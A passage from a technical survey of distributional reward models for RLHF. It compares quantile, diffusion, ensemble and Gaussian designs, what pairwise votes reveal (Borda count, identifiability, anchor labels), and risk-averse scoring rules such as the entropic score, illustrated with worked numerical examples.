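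A second network then chooses a weight for each attribute based on the prompt, and QRM uses these weights to average the attributes' quantiles. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles does not produce a mixture. Suppose every rater gives a response the top score of 1 for helpfulness and the bottom score of 0 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weight. Every quantile of the average is 0.5, just as it would be if every rater had scored the response 0.5 on both attributes. A mixture would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1. QRM's output can show a split among raters over one attribute, but it does not show a conflict between attributes.

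QRM also fits a separate regression for each quantile, so the predicted 30% quantile can be higher than the 40% quantile. Wang, He and colleagues criticise QRM for this and for unstable estimates at the extremes.

Dorka aims to model disagreement rather than estimation uncertainty, but leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations to future work. As in URM, the spread comes mostly from differences between the scores of similar responses. Linear regression on fixed features also widens the spread considerably, because any quality difference that a linear formula misses looks like randomness in the ratings.

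### Sampling rewards by diffusion

Wang, He and colleagues' Diffusion Reward Model outputs sampled rewards rather than the parameters of a distribution. It uses the same method as image generators that turn random noise into a picture in small steps. A frozen language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network, the diffusion head, then learns to turn noise into plausible rewards for that response.

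In training, the researchers take a known reward r₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

r_t = √ᾱ_t · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step number t rises, so noise gradually replaces the reward. The head receives r_t, t and the representation of the response, and learns to predict ε by minimising squared error. To score a new response, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sample rewards, whose average serves as an ordinary score.

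If the head learned the ten raters' distribution perfectly, about six of the 32 samples would be near 0 and the rest near 4. The number near 0 would vary by chance between about two and 11, and the average would typically be off by about 0.3. Drawing more samples reduces this sampling error, which is separate from both disagreement and estimation uncertainty and doesn't occur in the other designs.

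Wang, He and colleagues argue that earlier designs can't represent distributions of opinion with several peaks. This is true of Gaussian models, but the five-way classifier represents the ten raters' opinions exactly, and finer categories would add nothing because the scale has only five ratings. The diffusion head has a clearer advantage when there are many attributes. One version of the model generates rewards for 19 attributes together, so it can in principle learn that the people who find an answer unsafe also find it unhelpful. A table of every combination of five ratings on 19 attributes would need about 19 trillion entries. But each training example has labels for only some of the attributes, so the data contain limited evidence about how opinions on different attributes are correlated.

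A second version learns from pairwise preferences, which contain no reward values to add noise to. Wang, He and colleagues therefore assign 0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the rejected one. They also add a Bradley-Terry loss on the denoised rewards to keep the two in the right order. A kind of response that is preferred in some comparisons and rejected in others will then have both values as targets. This can produce two peaks in the reward distribution even if every annotator has the same mild opinion of the response and it was compared with alternatives of different quality.

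The sampling procedure also alters the learned distribution. At each step, the head makes one noise prediction that uses the response and one that doesn't. The method starts at the second prediction and moves towards the first by seven times the distance between them. Moving exactly that distance would give samples that follow the learned distribution, but moving seven times as far exaggerates whatever distinguishes this response from responses in general. A cluster containing 20% of the samples therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model predicts that 20% of people hold that view.

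Like URM and QRM, the version with 19 attributes learns from scores collected for other purposes, not from many raters' opinions of the same response. Its samples form several clusters more often when human ratings diverge, which suggests that they reflect some disagreement among raters. But the samples can also spread out when the frozen language model's representation omits something that affected the scores.

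### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, and its spread is the difference between their scores. Lou and colleagues built the ensemble URME from three copies of URM that differ in random seed, initial output-layer weights and training data order. They measure estimation uncertainty by the largest difference between any two models' rewards. Another measure is the largest variance that any of the three models predicts, which combines annotator disagreement with estimation uncertainty.

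The spread between models' outputs doesn't measure disagreement between raters. Suppose three scalar models learn from thousands of responses that divide people 8–2, as the ten raters were divided. All three will output about 3.2, so the ensemble's spread will be close to zero even though the raters are sharply divided. On an unfamiliar response that everybody would rate 0, the models might output 1, 2 and 3.5, so the spread would be large even though people agree.

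URME's three members start from the same pretrained reward model and learn from the same dataset, so they may share errors, and a small spread in their scores doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. Developers can make an ensemble represent annotator disagreement by fitting its members so that their votes split the way the annotators' votes did, but using different random seeds alone won't do this.

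*RewardUQ* (2026) is a framework for comparing methods of estimating uncertainty. It assumes that each response has a single true reward and represents uncertainty about it with upper and lower confidence bounds, so it does not measure disagreement among annotators.

### The designs compared

| Design | Output per response | Training labels | Shapes it can express | What its spread measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
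| Scalar | One number | Votes or ratings | None | No learned spread |
| Distributional preference learning, Gaussian | Mean and standard deviation | Pairwise votes | One peak | Disagreement and annotator error |
| Distributional preference learning, categorical | Ten probabilities | Pairwise votes | Several peaks | The same, plus a training bonus for spread |
| PURM | Mean and standard deviation | Pairwise votes | One peak | Disagreement, mixed with poor prediction |
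| Mean-Var (KL) | Mean and standard deviation | Several graded votes per pair | One peak, but polarised votes possible | Disagreement and annotator error |
| URM | Mean and standard deviation per attribute | One score per attribute | One peak per attribute | Both disagreement and estimation uncertainty |
| Five-way classifier | Five probabilities | Several ratings per response | Any pattern of ratings | Disagreement and annotator error |
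| DPRM | Six probabilities | Simulated crowd judgments | Any pattern of categories | A language model's estimate of disagreement |
| Ordinal probabilistic reward | Probabilities of ordered ratings | Votes and quality labels | Several peaks, unless labels remove them | Disagreement that the quality labels leave |
| QRM | 19 quantiles per attribute | Attribute scores | Several clusters per attribute | Disagreement, mixed with poor prediction |
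| Diffusion Reward Model | Sampled rewards | Attribute scores or pairwise votes | Several peaks | Disagreement, mixed with poor prediction |
| Ensemble with different seeds | One score per member | Same as its members | Scatter between members | Estimation uncertainty |

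## What pairwise votes can and cannot reveal

Many of the distributional models described above learn from votes between two responses. A vote shows which response an annotator prefers but not by how much, and reward models usually learn from votes pooled across annotators. Both limit what the models can learn, even from unlimited data.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on votes from people with different values ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. They assumed unlimited votes, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to another response, with its comparison against itself counted as one half.

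The proof relies on the slope of the loss being zero at its minimum. Apart from a small regularisation term, this requires every response a to satisfy

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

where σ is the logistic function, c runs over all responses including a itself, and p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c. In words, the model's predicted vote shares for a add up to its actual vote shares. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a larger total on the right must have a higher score. That total, divided by the number of responses, is the Borda count.

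With only two responses, the majority's choice has the higher Borda count. Suppose 60% of people value response A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The fitted model scores A 0.405 higher, as it would for any 60–40 split in favour of A, but the mean value is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. Choosing A over B gives each person in the majority 0.1 more and each person in the minority 1 less. If people had reported their values directly, a model trained to minimise squared error would have learned the two means and scored B higher.

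Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

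With three or more responses, the model can disagree with the majority as well as with the mean. This example comes from one of their proofs:

| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A has a mean of 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A also wins 60% of the votes against either B or C. But B wins 90% of the votes against C, which raises its Borda count to 0.60, above A's 0.57. The fitted Bradley-Terry model scores B about 0.15 higher than A and predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do. Without C in the data, the model would rank A first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developers collected.

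Reward model training rarely meets the theorem's conditions in practice. Developers compare each response with only one or a few others, and a neural network can't score every response independently. If the pairs aren't uniformly random, each response's predicted vote total still matches its actual total, but each response is compared with a different mix of others, so the ranking may not exactly match the Borda count.

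### Strength of preference

The Borda count differs from the mean because it replaces each person's value for a response with the response's percentile in that person's own ranking, then averages the percentiles. Someone who ranks a response last because they find it disastrous therefore has the same influence as someone who thinks it is only slightly worse than the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be good or bad. It underweights the low-income students, but it also prevents a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result. People can still sometimes manipulate the result in their favor by misreporting their rankings.

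No algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by mean value from votes alone. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for a mean of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for a mean of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so an algorithm given only the votes must produce the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for at least one. This limit applies to distributional reward models as well as scalar ones.

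Votes on a single pair can't show whether annotators are nearly indifferent or sharply polarised, because either can produce a 60–40 split.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the ranking by mean value if the values people assign to each response vary independently around its mean, the variation follows the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. The normal distribution satisfies that further condition. The ranking can go wrong when some responses divide people more than others, which is the situation distributional models are designed for.

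### When votes reveal disagreement

Adding a spread to the model doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In the first example, the standard deviation of people's values is 0.49 for A and 0.05 for B. A Gaussian model with the correct means and standard deviations would predict that 24% of people prefer A, but 60% do. Training on the votes therefore pushes A's mean above B's, just as in a scalar model. The Gaussian prediction is wrong here because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution and treats a person's values for A and B as independent.

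Votes can still contain evidence about which responses are divisive. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this with artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. For an option a of 0.8 or above, half the people valued it at 2a and half at 0, so its mean value was still a. The scalar model's scores closely followed the Borda count, which falls from 0.90 just below the cutoff to 0.45 at the cutoff. Even option 1, which has the highest mean value, has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as option 0.45. The distributional models correctly gave the options above 0.8 a large spread.

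They could do this because a divisive option can win the same share of votes against weak and strong alternatives. Option 0.9 wins half its votes against both option 0.1 and option 0.7, while an uncontroversial option such as 0.45 always beats 0.1 and always loses to 0.7. A reward model can detect this pattern if its training data compares a response, or many similar ones, with both weak and strong alternatives.

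Even a full set of pairwise votes sometimes cannot show which response is the compromise. Another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs contains an example with two annotators. One ranks three responses B, A, C and the other ranks them C, A, B, so A is the compromise, while B and C are each one annotator's favourite and the other's last choice. If the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A instead, B is the compromise. In both cases, every pair splits 1–1, and a Gaussian model fits the votes perfectly by giving all three responses the same mean, whatever their spreads. If the developers recorded who cast each vote, they could reconstruct the two rankings and identify the compromise, but pooling the votes destroys this information.

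### Shift and scale in Gaussian models

A Gaussian reward model has a further problem even if its assumptions are correct. Its predicted vote depends only on the ratio

(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

where μ is a response's mean and σ its standard deviation. Adding the same number to both means leaves the gap between them unchanged. Multiplying both means and both standard deviations by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. Fang and colleagues state this as a formal result, and credit a 2025 thesis by Evan Frick with an earlier, brief discussion of the problem.

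If 60% of people prefer A, the gap between the means divided by the combined spread must be 0.253. The gap could be 0.253 with a spread of 1, or 2.53 with a spread of 10. Both predict the same votes, even though the first describes a population whose values are close together and the second a population with large differences. A Bradley-Terry model avoids this scaling problem because its formula fixes the amount of noise, so only the zero point is arbitrary.

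The problem is worse when people compare only responses to the same prompt, because the votes are then compatible with a different shift and scale for every prompt. A model may assign a standard deviation of 2 to answers to a political question and 1 to recipes even if the political answers don't divide people more. Because all prompts share the same network, large differences in scale are less likely but still possible.

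When a prompt has few responses, even their relative spreads are uncertain. A Gaussian model of n responses has n means and n standard deviations, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns once the shift and scale are fixed. The votes provide one vote share for each pair of responses, or n(n − 1)/2 in total. Two responses therefore give one share for two unknowns, and three give three shares for four unknowns. PersonalLLM has eight responses per prompt, which give 28 shares for 14 unknowns. That is enough in principle unless the means are too similar.

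Shifting or rescaling all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change which response has the highest mean, or the highest mean minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, so best-of-N would choose the same response. Rescaling would change how PPO behaves, because scaling up every reward has the same effect as reducing the KL penalty. If fixing the scale appears to improve best-of-N, the improvement must come from something else, such as better estimates of the responses' relative means and spreads.

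Graded votes can set the scale without any new kind of label. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that binary votes discard useful information, such as ties and judgments that one response is only "slightly better". Zhang and colleagues' Mean-Var (KL) model, for example, treats a reward gap of more than 1.5 in either direction as a significant preference. About 15% of annotators would have significant preferences with a mean gap of 0.253 and a combined spread of 1, compared with about 88% with a mean gap of 2.53 and a combined spread of 10, even though the binary votes are identical. Graded votes can set the scale only if annotators use "significant" in roughly the same way.

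### Two anchor thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix both the shift and the scale with anchor labels, which record whether a response's value exceeds a fixed threshold when judged alone. They use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ below τ₂. If a response's values follow a bell curve, the share of people whose value exceeds threshold k is

q_k = Φ((μ − τ_k) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Writing z_k for the number at which Φ equals q_k gives two equations, μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting one from the other eliminates μ, so

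σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people value a response above −1 and 16% value it above 1, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1. This gives σ = 2/2 = 1 and μ = −1 + 1 = 0. For a second response with shares of 69% and 31%, z₁ is about 0.5 and z₂ about −0.5, so σ = 2/1 = 2 and μ is again 0. Votes between the two responses would split 50–50 whatever their spreads, but the anchor labels show that people's values for the second are twice as spread out.

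A single threshold wouldn't be enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation of the values people assign to a response. If 84% of people value a response above −1, the mean could be 0 with a standard deviation of 1, or 1 with a standard deviation of 2.

The solution also assumes that values follow a bell curve. Two anchors determine the mean and spread of such a curve, but they can give badly misleading estimates for a population with two opposing camps. Suppose 49% of people value a response at 3, 49% at −3 and 2% at 0. The true standard deviation is about 3. The shares above the two thresholds are 51% and 49%, so z₁ and z₂ are nearly equal and the formula gives σ ≈ 40. Without the 2% in the middle, the formula would divide by zero.

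### The training loss and the convergence theorem

The model doesn't solve these equations separately for each response. Fang and colleagues train it on votes and anchor labels together, with the loss

L = L_votes + λ · L_anchors

L_votes is the soft-label loss, but it uses the Gaussian formula instead of the logistic one. For L_anchors, the two thresholds divide responses into low, middle and high classes, with predicted probabilities 1 − q₁, q₁ − q₂ and q₂. The loss for each response is −log of the predicted probability of its actual class. In the example with a mean of 0, the three probabilities are 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16 when the standard deviation is 1, and 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31 when it is 2. The weight λ was 0.1 in the experiments with language models.

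Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimated mean and spread approach the true ones as the data grow. Part of the error comes from approximating the true functions with a limited number of simpler ones, and it shrinks as that number increases. The rest comes from sampling and shrinks with more votes and more anchor labels. The smaller dataset determines how fast the overall error shrinks, so collecting many more votes can't make up for a shortage of anchor labels. When the two parts of the error are optimally balanced, it shrinks as fast as possible for estimating a general smooth function.

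The central step of the proof shows that any error in the mean or the logarithm of the spread raises the expected anchor loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared error. That multiple is small when the thresholds are so close together that the two labels are nearly redundant, or so extreme that almost every response gets the same label.

This step uses only the fact that the votes' expected loss is lowest at the true functions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adding votes to the anchor labels makes the estimates more accurate, although adding them may help in practice.

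The guarantee is also weak for large models. The error shrinks as n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the smaller dataset, α measures how smooth the true functions are, and d is the number of dimensions in the model's representation of a response. With α = 2 and d = 10, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. Language models use thousands of dimensions, which makes the rate too slow to be useful. The theorem also assumes a fixed representation, but training a reward model normally changes it.

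### The simulation

Fang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. Each prompt and each response was a list of ten random numbers, and fixed formulas gave every response a true mean and standard deviation, the latter between 0.01 and 3. They simulated several votes on each pair (the paper gives five in one place and ten in another). For the anchor labels, they drew a random value from each response's bell curve and compared it with both thresholds.

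The experiments used small neural networks trained on 10,000 examples, with results averaged over 20 random seeds. The two-anchor model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while the models trained only on votes did not. It also predicted votes more accurately. More anchor labels improved the results. When up to 40% of the anchor labels were changed to a random wrong class, the two-anchor model performed worse but still beat the ordinary Gaussian model.

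This supports the mathematics, but the conditions were ideal. The true distributions were bell curves, people's values for different responses were independent, and every anchor label was drawn at random from the correct distribution.

Fang and colleagues report the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the estimated and true values. Adding the same number to every mean, or multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number, changes neither correlation, so any improvement the anchors made in these correlations can't come from fixing a single overall shift and scale. The anchors must have corrected differences between prompts or provided new information about individual responses.

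### Where the anchor labels come from

Existing preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with AI models. One set came from Skywork, a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Two others came from the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Instruction following and factual correctness together made up half of the weighted total, and completeness, clarity, conciseness and safety made up the rest. For each source, they set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, which labelled about a quarter of the responses low, half middle and a quarter high.

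These labels don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Suppose a third of people consider a response poor, a third average and a third excellent. The theorem assumes that the response's anchor labels vary in the same proportions. But a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, and the DeepSeek models ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from their output. Each source therefore gives this response one fixed label, which might be the same label it gives a response that everybody considers average.

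The anchor loss then rewards a small spread, however much people disagree. For example, if a response is labelled "middle", with thresholds at −1 and 1 and a predicted mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.68, for a loss of 0.38. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.95 and cuts the loss to 0.05. The loss favours a larger spread mainly when the network can't predict exactly which side of a threshold a response's score will fall on, so the spread reflects prediction error rather than human disagreement.

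Human disagreement can still influence the spread through the votes. Suppose the anchor labels lead the model to put A's mean 4 above B's, but people prefer A by only 60 to 40. To fit both, the combined spread must be 4/0.253, or about 16. A large spread is appropriate if people are divided over A and B. But the model would also learn a large spread if the AI judge overrates A because it is long, and people see little difference between the two. The learned spread therefore mixes disagreement among people with differences between the judge's ratings and human opinion. On PersonalLLM, the spread can't measure human disagreement directly, since the votes come from reward models too.

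Fang and colleagues find that, on real datasets, the predicted means and standard deviations are strongly correlated without anchors, and that adding anchors weakens this correlation. They offer this as evidence that the anchors separate quality from uncertainty. However, the standard deviations could also be uncorrelated with the means if they measured the judge's errors. A more direct test would compare the predicted standard deviations with how much people's ratings of the same response vary.

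Human anchor labels would fit the theorem better, and Fang and colleagues' method allows for them. Some could be derived from HelpSteer2's individual helpfulness ratings, for instance by checking whether each annotator rated a response at or above the middle of the scale, and whether they gave it the top rating. Labels for the same response would then vary when annotators' opinions did. For now, the two-anchor model has a well-defined scale, but there is no good evidence that its spread measures human disagreement. The AI labels also teach the model which responses are good, so they could improve its performance even if its spread were meaningless.

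### A shared reward with different annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, take a different approach to disagreement. They keep information about who cast each vote, but assume that everyone shares the same underlying reward. Annotators differ only in how closely their votes follow it. An annotator with traits x prefers A to B with probability

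σ(k(x) · [r(A) − r(B)])

where σ is again the logistic function and k(x) is what they call the annotator's rationality. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, an annotator with k = 2 prefers A 88% of the time and one with k = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. When k is negative, the annotator tends to choose the response with the lower reward.

This model has its own scaling problem, because doubling every reward and halving every k leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun solve it by fixing part of the formula for k in advance and estimating the rest. This requires no extra labels, because the choice of unit is a convention. Anchor labels set a unit and also add information about individual responses.

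Liu, Lu and Sun applied the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The estimated k was 0.28 higher than the baseline group's for annotators aged 55 to 64, and 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models. They interpret these differences as differences in rationality, but a group could also have a low k because its tastes differ from the average. In the example where 40% of people strongly prefer B, the model could fit both groups only by giving the minority a negative k, which would treat them as choosing the worse response by mistake or on purpose. The model also can't represent two groups that agree about recipes but disagree about politics.

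Liu, Lu and Sun also calculate a confidence interval for each reward. Differences between annotators widen it, because the model has to estimate both k and the reward from the same votes. But the interval measures uncertainty in the estimate, not disagreement, so it shrinks towards zero as votes are added. In one simulation, its average length fell from 0.419 with 200 comparisons to 0.224 with 600.

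In one test, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183. Liu, Lu and Sun count this as a tie, meaning that the data are insufficient to show which review has the higher shared reward. The result would look the same whether readers were indifferent between the reviews or sharply divided over them.

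## Turning a reward distribution into one score

PPO and best-of-N both need one number for each response. A distributional reward model can therefore change their results only if its training gives it more accurate averages than a scalar model's, or if the rule that turns its distribution into a score takes the spread into account.

Suppose ten people rate two responses to the same prompt, one polarising and one bland. Eight give the polarising response a 1 and two give it a −2, while all ten give the bland response 0.3. The polarising response has a mean of 0.4, a variance of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Ranking by the mean narrowly selects the polarising response, but most rules that penalise spread select the bland one.

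### From the mean to the worst case

The mean gives every rater the same weight and ignores the spread. A worst-case rule instead scores a response by its lowest rating, which is −2 for the polarising response. This score depends heavily on how many people rate the response. If 1% of the population hates it, a group of ten raters will include at least one of them about 10% of the time and a group of 100 about 63% of the time, so the score tends to fall as more people rate it. The rule doesn't work with a Gaussian reward model, because a Gaussian has no lowest value.

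A low quantile is usually less extreme, but it can change abruptly with the level chosen. The polarising response ranks below the bland one at the 10% quantile, where it scores −2, but above it at the 25% quantile, where it scores 1. A quantile also doesn't depend on how bad the ratings below it are. The 25% quantile would still be 1 if the two unhappy raters had given −20. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take those ratings into account, because it averages the worst share of the ratings. The worst half of the polarising response's ratings is two −2s and three 1s, which average −0.2.

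Other rules subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the mean. Subtracting one standard deviation gives the polarising response a score of −0.8. For a Gaussian reward model, subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation is equivalent to taking a low quantile, since the 10% quantile is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues use quantiles in their best-of-N experiments.

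### An adversary who pays to reweight the raters

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a score that connects several of these rules. Imagine an adversary who reweights the ten raters to make a response look as bad as possible. If this were free, the adversary would put all the weight on the two unhappy raters and the score would be −2. Hahami and colleagues instead make the adversary pay for moving away from the original distribution, p. For a reweighted distribution Q, the total is

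E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

where E_Q[r] is the average reward under Q and β is the price of each nat of KL divergence. The adversary chooses the Q with the lowest total. This is a form of distributionally robust optimization, which judges a choice by how it would do under the worst plausible distribution.

To find that Q, set the derivative of the total with respect to each weight to zero, while keeping the sum of the weights at one. The solution is

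Q(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)]

so the adversary gives extra weight to low rewards. Taking logarithms gives log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C. Averaging this over Q and multiplying by β shows that the adversary pays −E_Q[r] − β log C. Adding the average reward, E_Q[r], leaves only the last term:

score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

This is the entropic score. At β = 1, the adversary raises the unhappy raters' share of the weight from 20% to 83%. That lowers the polarising response's average to −1.50, and adding the 0.93 penalty for reweighting gives a score of −0.57. At β = 0.1, almost all the weight goes to the unhappy raters because the penalty is only 0.16, and the score is −1.84. The bland response scores 0.3 at any β, since reweighting identical ratings doesn't change their average. The polarising response scores lower than the bland one when β is below about 7.8.

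As β grows, reweighting becomes too expensive and the entropic score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the worst case. Between these limits, Hahami and colleagues expand it as

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a bell curve, every term after the variance is zero, so the mean minus σ²/(2β) is exactly the entropic score. For other distributions it is an approximation, and it can be a bad one. At β = 1 it gives the polarising response −0.32, which is too lenient because it ignores how far the two low ratings lie below the rest. At β = 0.1 it gives −6.8, although no rater scored the response below −2.

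Scores that low can produce absurd choices. At β = 0.1, the variance formula would rank the polarising response below one that all ten people rated −3, even though all ten prefer the polarising response. Using the exact entropic score rules out this error, because that score is never below the lowest rating.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as a default for small samples. With five scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance, and the later terms in the expansion are even harder to estimate. The exact formula is also unreliable with few ratings. If 20% of people dislike a response, a group of five raters will include none of them 33% of the time, and either formula will then estimate a penalty of zero.

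The pessimism comes from the adversary, not from uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues also derive a score with the opposite sign, β log E[e^(r/β)], by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over possible rewards. Spread in the rewards raises this score, and the polarising response gets 0.79 at β = 1.

### Penalising the standard deviation

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropic score to choose among candidate responses when raters disagree. Its β is the inverse of the β used here, so a larger β in *DARC* means more caution. The paper also shows that a different limit on the adversary produces a penalty on the standard deviation.

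In that version, reweighting is free up to a maximum distance and forbidden beyond it. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared proportional change in the weights. If it can be at most ρ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the adversary can't push the average below

μ − √ρ · σ

With ρ = 1, the adversary can raise the unhappy raters' share from 20% to 60%, which lowers the polarising response's average to −0.8, exactly one standard deviation below its original mean. The formula stays exact until √ρ reaches 2, when the unhappy raters have all the weight and the score is −2. Beyond that point, the formula gives scores below −2, which no reweighting could produce.

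Zou and colleagues also define a risk premium, the mean minus the entropic score. For the polarising response at β = 1, it is 0.4 − (−0.57) = 0.97. A developer can exclude responses whose premium exceeds a chosen limit, or subtract a further multiple of the premium from the score. Another of their rules uses disagreement as a tie-breaker, choosing the response with the smallest standard deviation among those whose entropic scores are close to the best.

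### Choosing β

Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the entropic score, so the ranking doesn't change. Zou and colleagues count this as an advantage because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. But the scale is often arbitrary too, and changing it can change the ranking. At β = 10, the polarising response scores 0.32 and beats the bland one. Doubling every reward raises the polarising response's score to 0.48 and the bland one's to 0.60, so the choice reverses. Quantiles and penalties on the standard deviation avoid this problem because doubling every reward doubles the score. A penalty on the variance doesn't avoid it, so the unidentified scale of Gaussian reward models matters even for best-of-N.

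Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to PPO's KL penalty coefficient, so there is no separate penalty to tune. They call this a simplification and note that the KL coefficient limits how far the policy moves, while β expresses how much the developer distrusts the reward.

Using the same value for both makes PPO very sensitive to it. Suppose the reference model writes the polarising and bland responses equally often. At β = 1, when the best policy writes one of the two, it writes the polarising one 52% of the time under the mean and 29% under the entropic score. At β = 0.1, these rates become 73% and about one in two billion. A low β both increases the penalty for disagreement and makes the policy respond more strongly to any difference in score. Best-of-N would select the bland response under the entropic score at either value of β.

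### When the spread is disagreement

Hahami and colleagues designed their rule for uncertainty in the reward model's estimates, and state that the variance is useful only if it tracks that uncertainty. Zou and colleagues apply the same formula to disagreement between raters.

Adding raters shrinks a penalty for estimation uncertainty but not a penalty for disagreement. Suppose a developer subtracts two standard errors from the mean to guard against estimation uncertainty. With ten raters, the polarising response loses 0.76 and scores −0.36, below the bland response. With 1,000 raters who divide in the same proportion, it loses only 0.08 and scores 0.32, above the bland response. The entropic score at β = 1 is −0.57 in both cases, because its penalty depends on how much the raters disagree, not on how accurately the mean is estimated.

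The main objection to penalising disagreement is that it also penalises responses that only a minority needs. For example, eight people might rate a niche response 0 and two might rate it 3, perhaps because it mentions financial aid that only those two qualify for. Its variance is 1.44, the same as the polarising response's. The two people rate it 2.7 higher than the bland response, and the other eight rate it 0.3 lower.

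| Rule | Polarising (eight 1s, two −2s) | Niche (eight 0s, two 3s) | Bland (all 0.3) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.80 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β), β = 1 | −0.32 | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | −0.57 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Entropic, β = 5 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Average of the worst half | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% quantile | −2.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
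| Worst case | −2.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

All but one of the penalising rules in the table reject the niche response. Penalties on the variance or standard deviation are the crudest, because they subtract the same amount whether the minority loves or hates the response. The entropic score partly distinguishes the two cases. At β = 1, its risk premium is 0.39 for the niche response and 0.97 for the polarising one, and for any β between about 1.6 and 7.8 it rejects the polarising response and accepts the niche one. The objection is therefore strongest against variance penalties and strong pessimism. It is weaker against a mild entropic penalty, but a developer who ties β to a PPO coefficient of 0.1 can't choose a mild one.

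### Does the penalty protect the worst-served users?

One reply to the objection is that pessimism protects the people a response serves worst. It does protect them when it rejects the polarising response, which gives two people 2.3 less each than the bland one and eight people 0.7 more each. A developer may reasonably refuse to impose that loss for that gain. The defence is weaker for the niche response, because the penalty there protects eight people who would lose only 0.3 each.

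Zou and colleagues relate the entropic score to a standard model of a risk-averse person. The model applies to one person facing a gamble, such as an 80% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of −2. The ten raters don't face a gamble, because two of them are certain to dislike the response. Applying the model to the group requires a moral judgment, beyond the mathematics, about how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

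A distribution for each response also can't show whether the same people are dissatisfied every time. Suppose a model answers two prompts, and each response is rated −2 by two of ten people and 1 by the other eight. If the same two people dislike both responses, their ratings total −4 each and everyone else's total 2. If different people dislike each response, four people total −1 and six total 2. The reward model predicts the same two distributions in both cases. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for tasks with several steps and propose learning a set of complete reward functions instead. They consider it unimportant when a language model gives a single response, because the distribution for that response is enough to judge its risk. That is true of one response, but a deployed model answers the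 same people many times, so protecting a neglected group requires knowing who gave which ratings.

### Are uncontroversial responses easier to verify?

Zou and colleagues offer a second defence of penalising disagreement. The error in an estimated mean is proportional to the standard deviation, so people's average opinion of a divisive response is harder to measure. The polarising and bland responses have mean scores 0.1 apart. Reducing two standard errors to that size takes 576 raters for the polarising response, but only four for a response with a standard deviation of 0.1.

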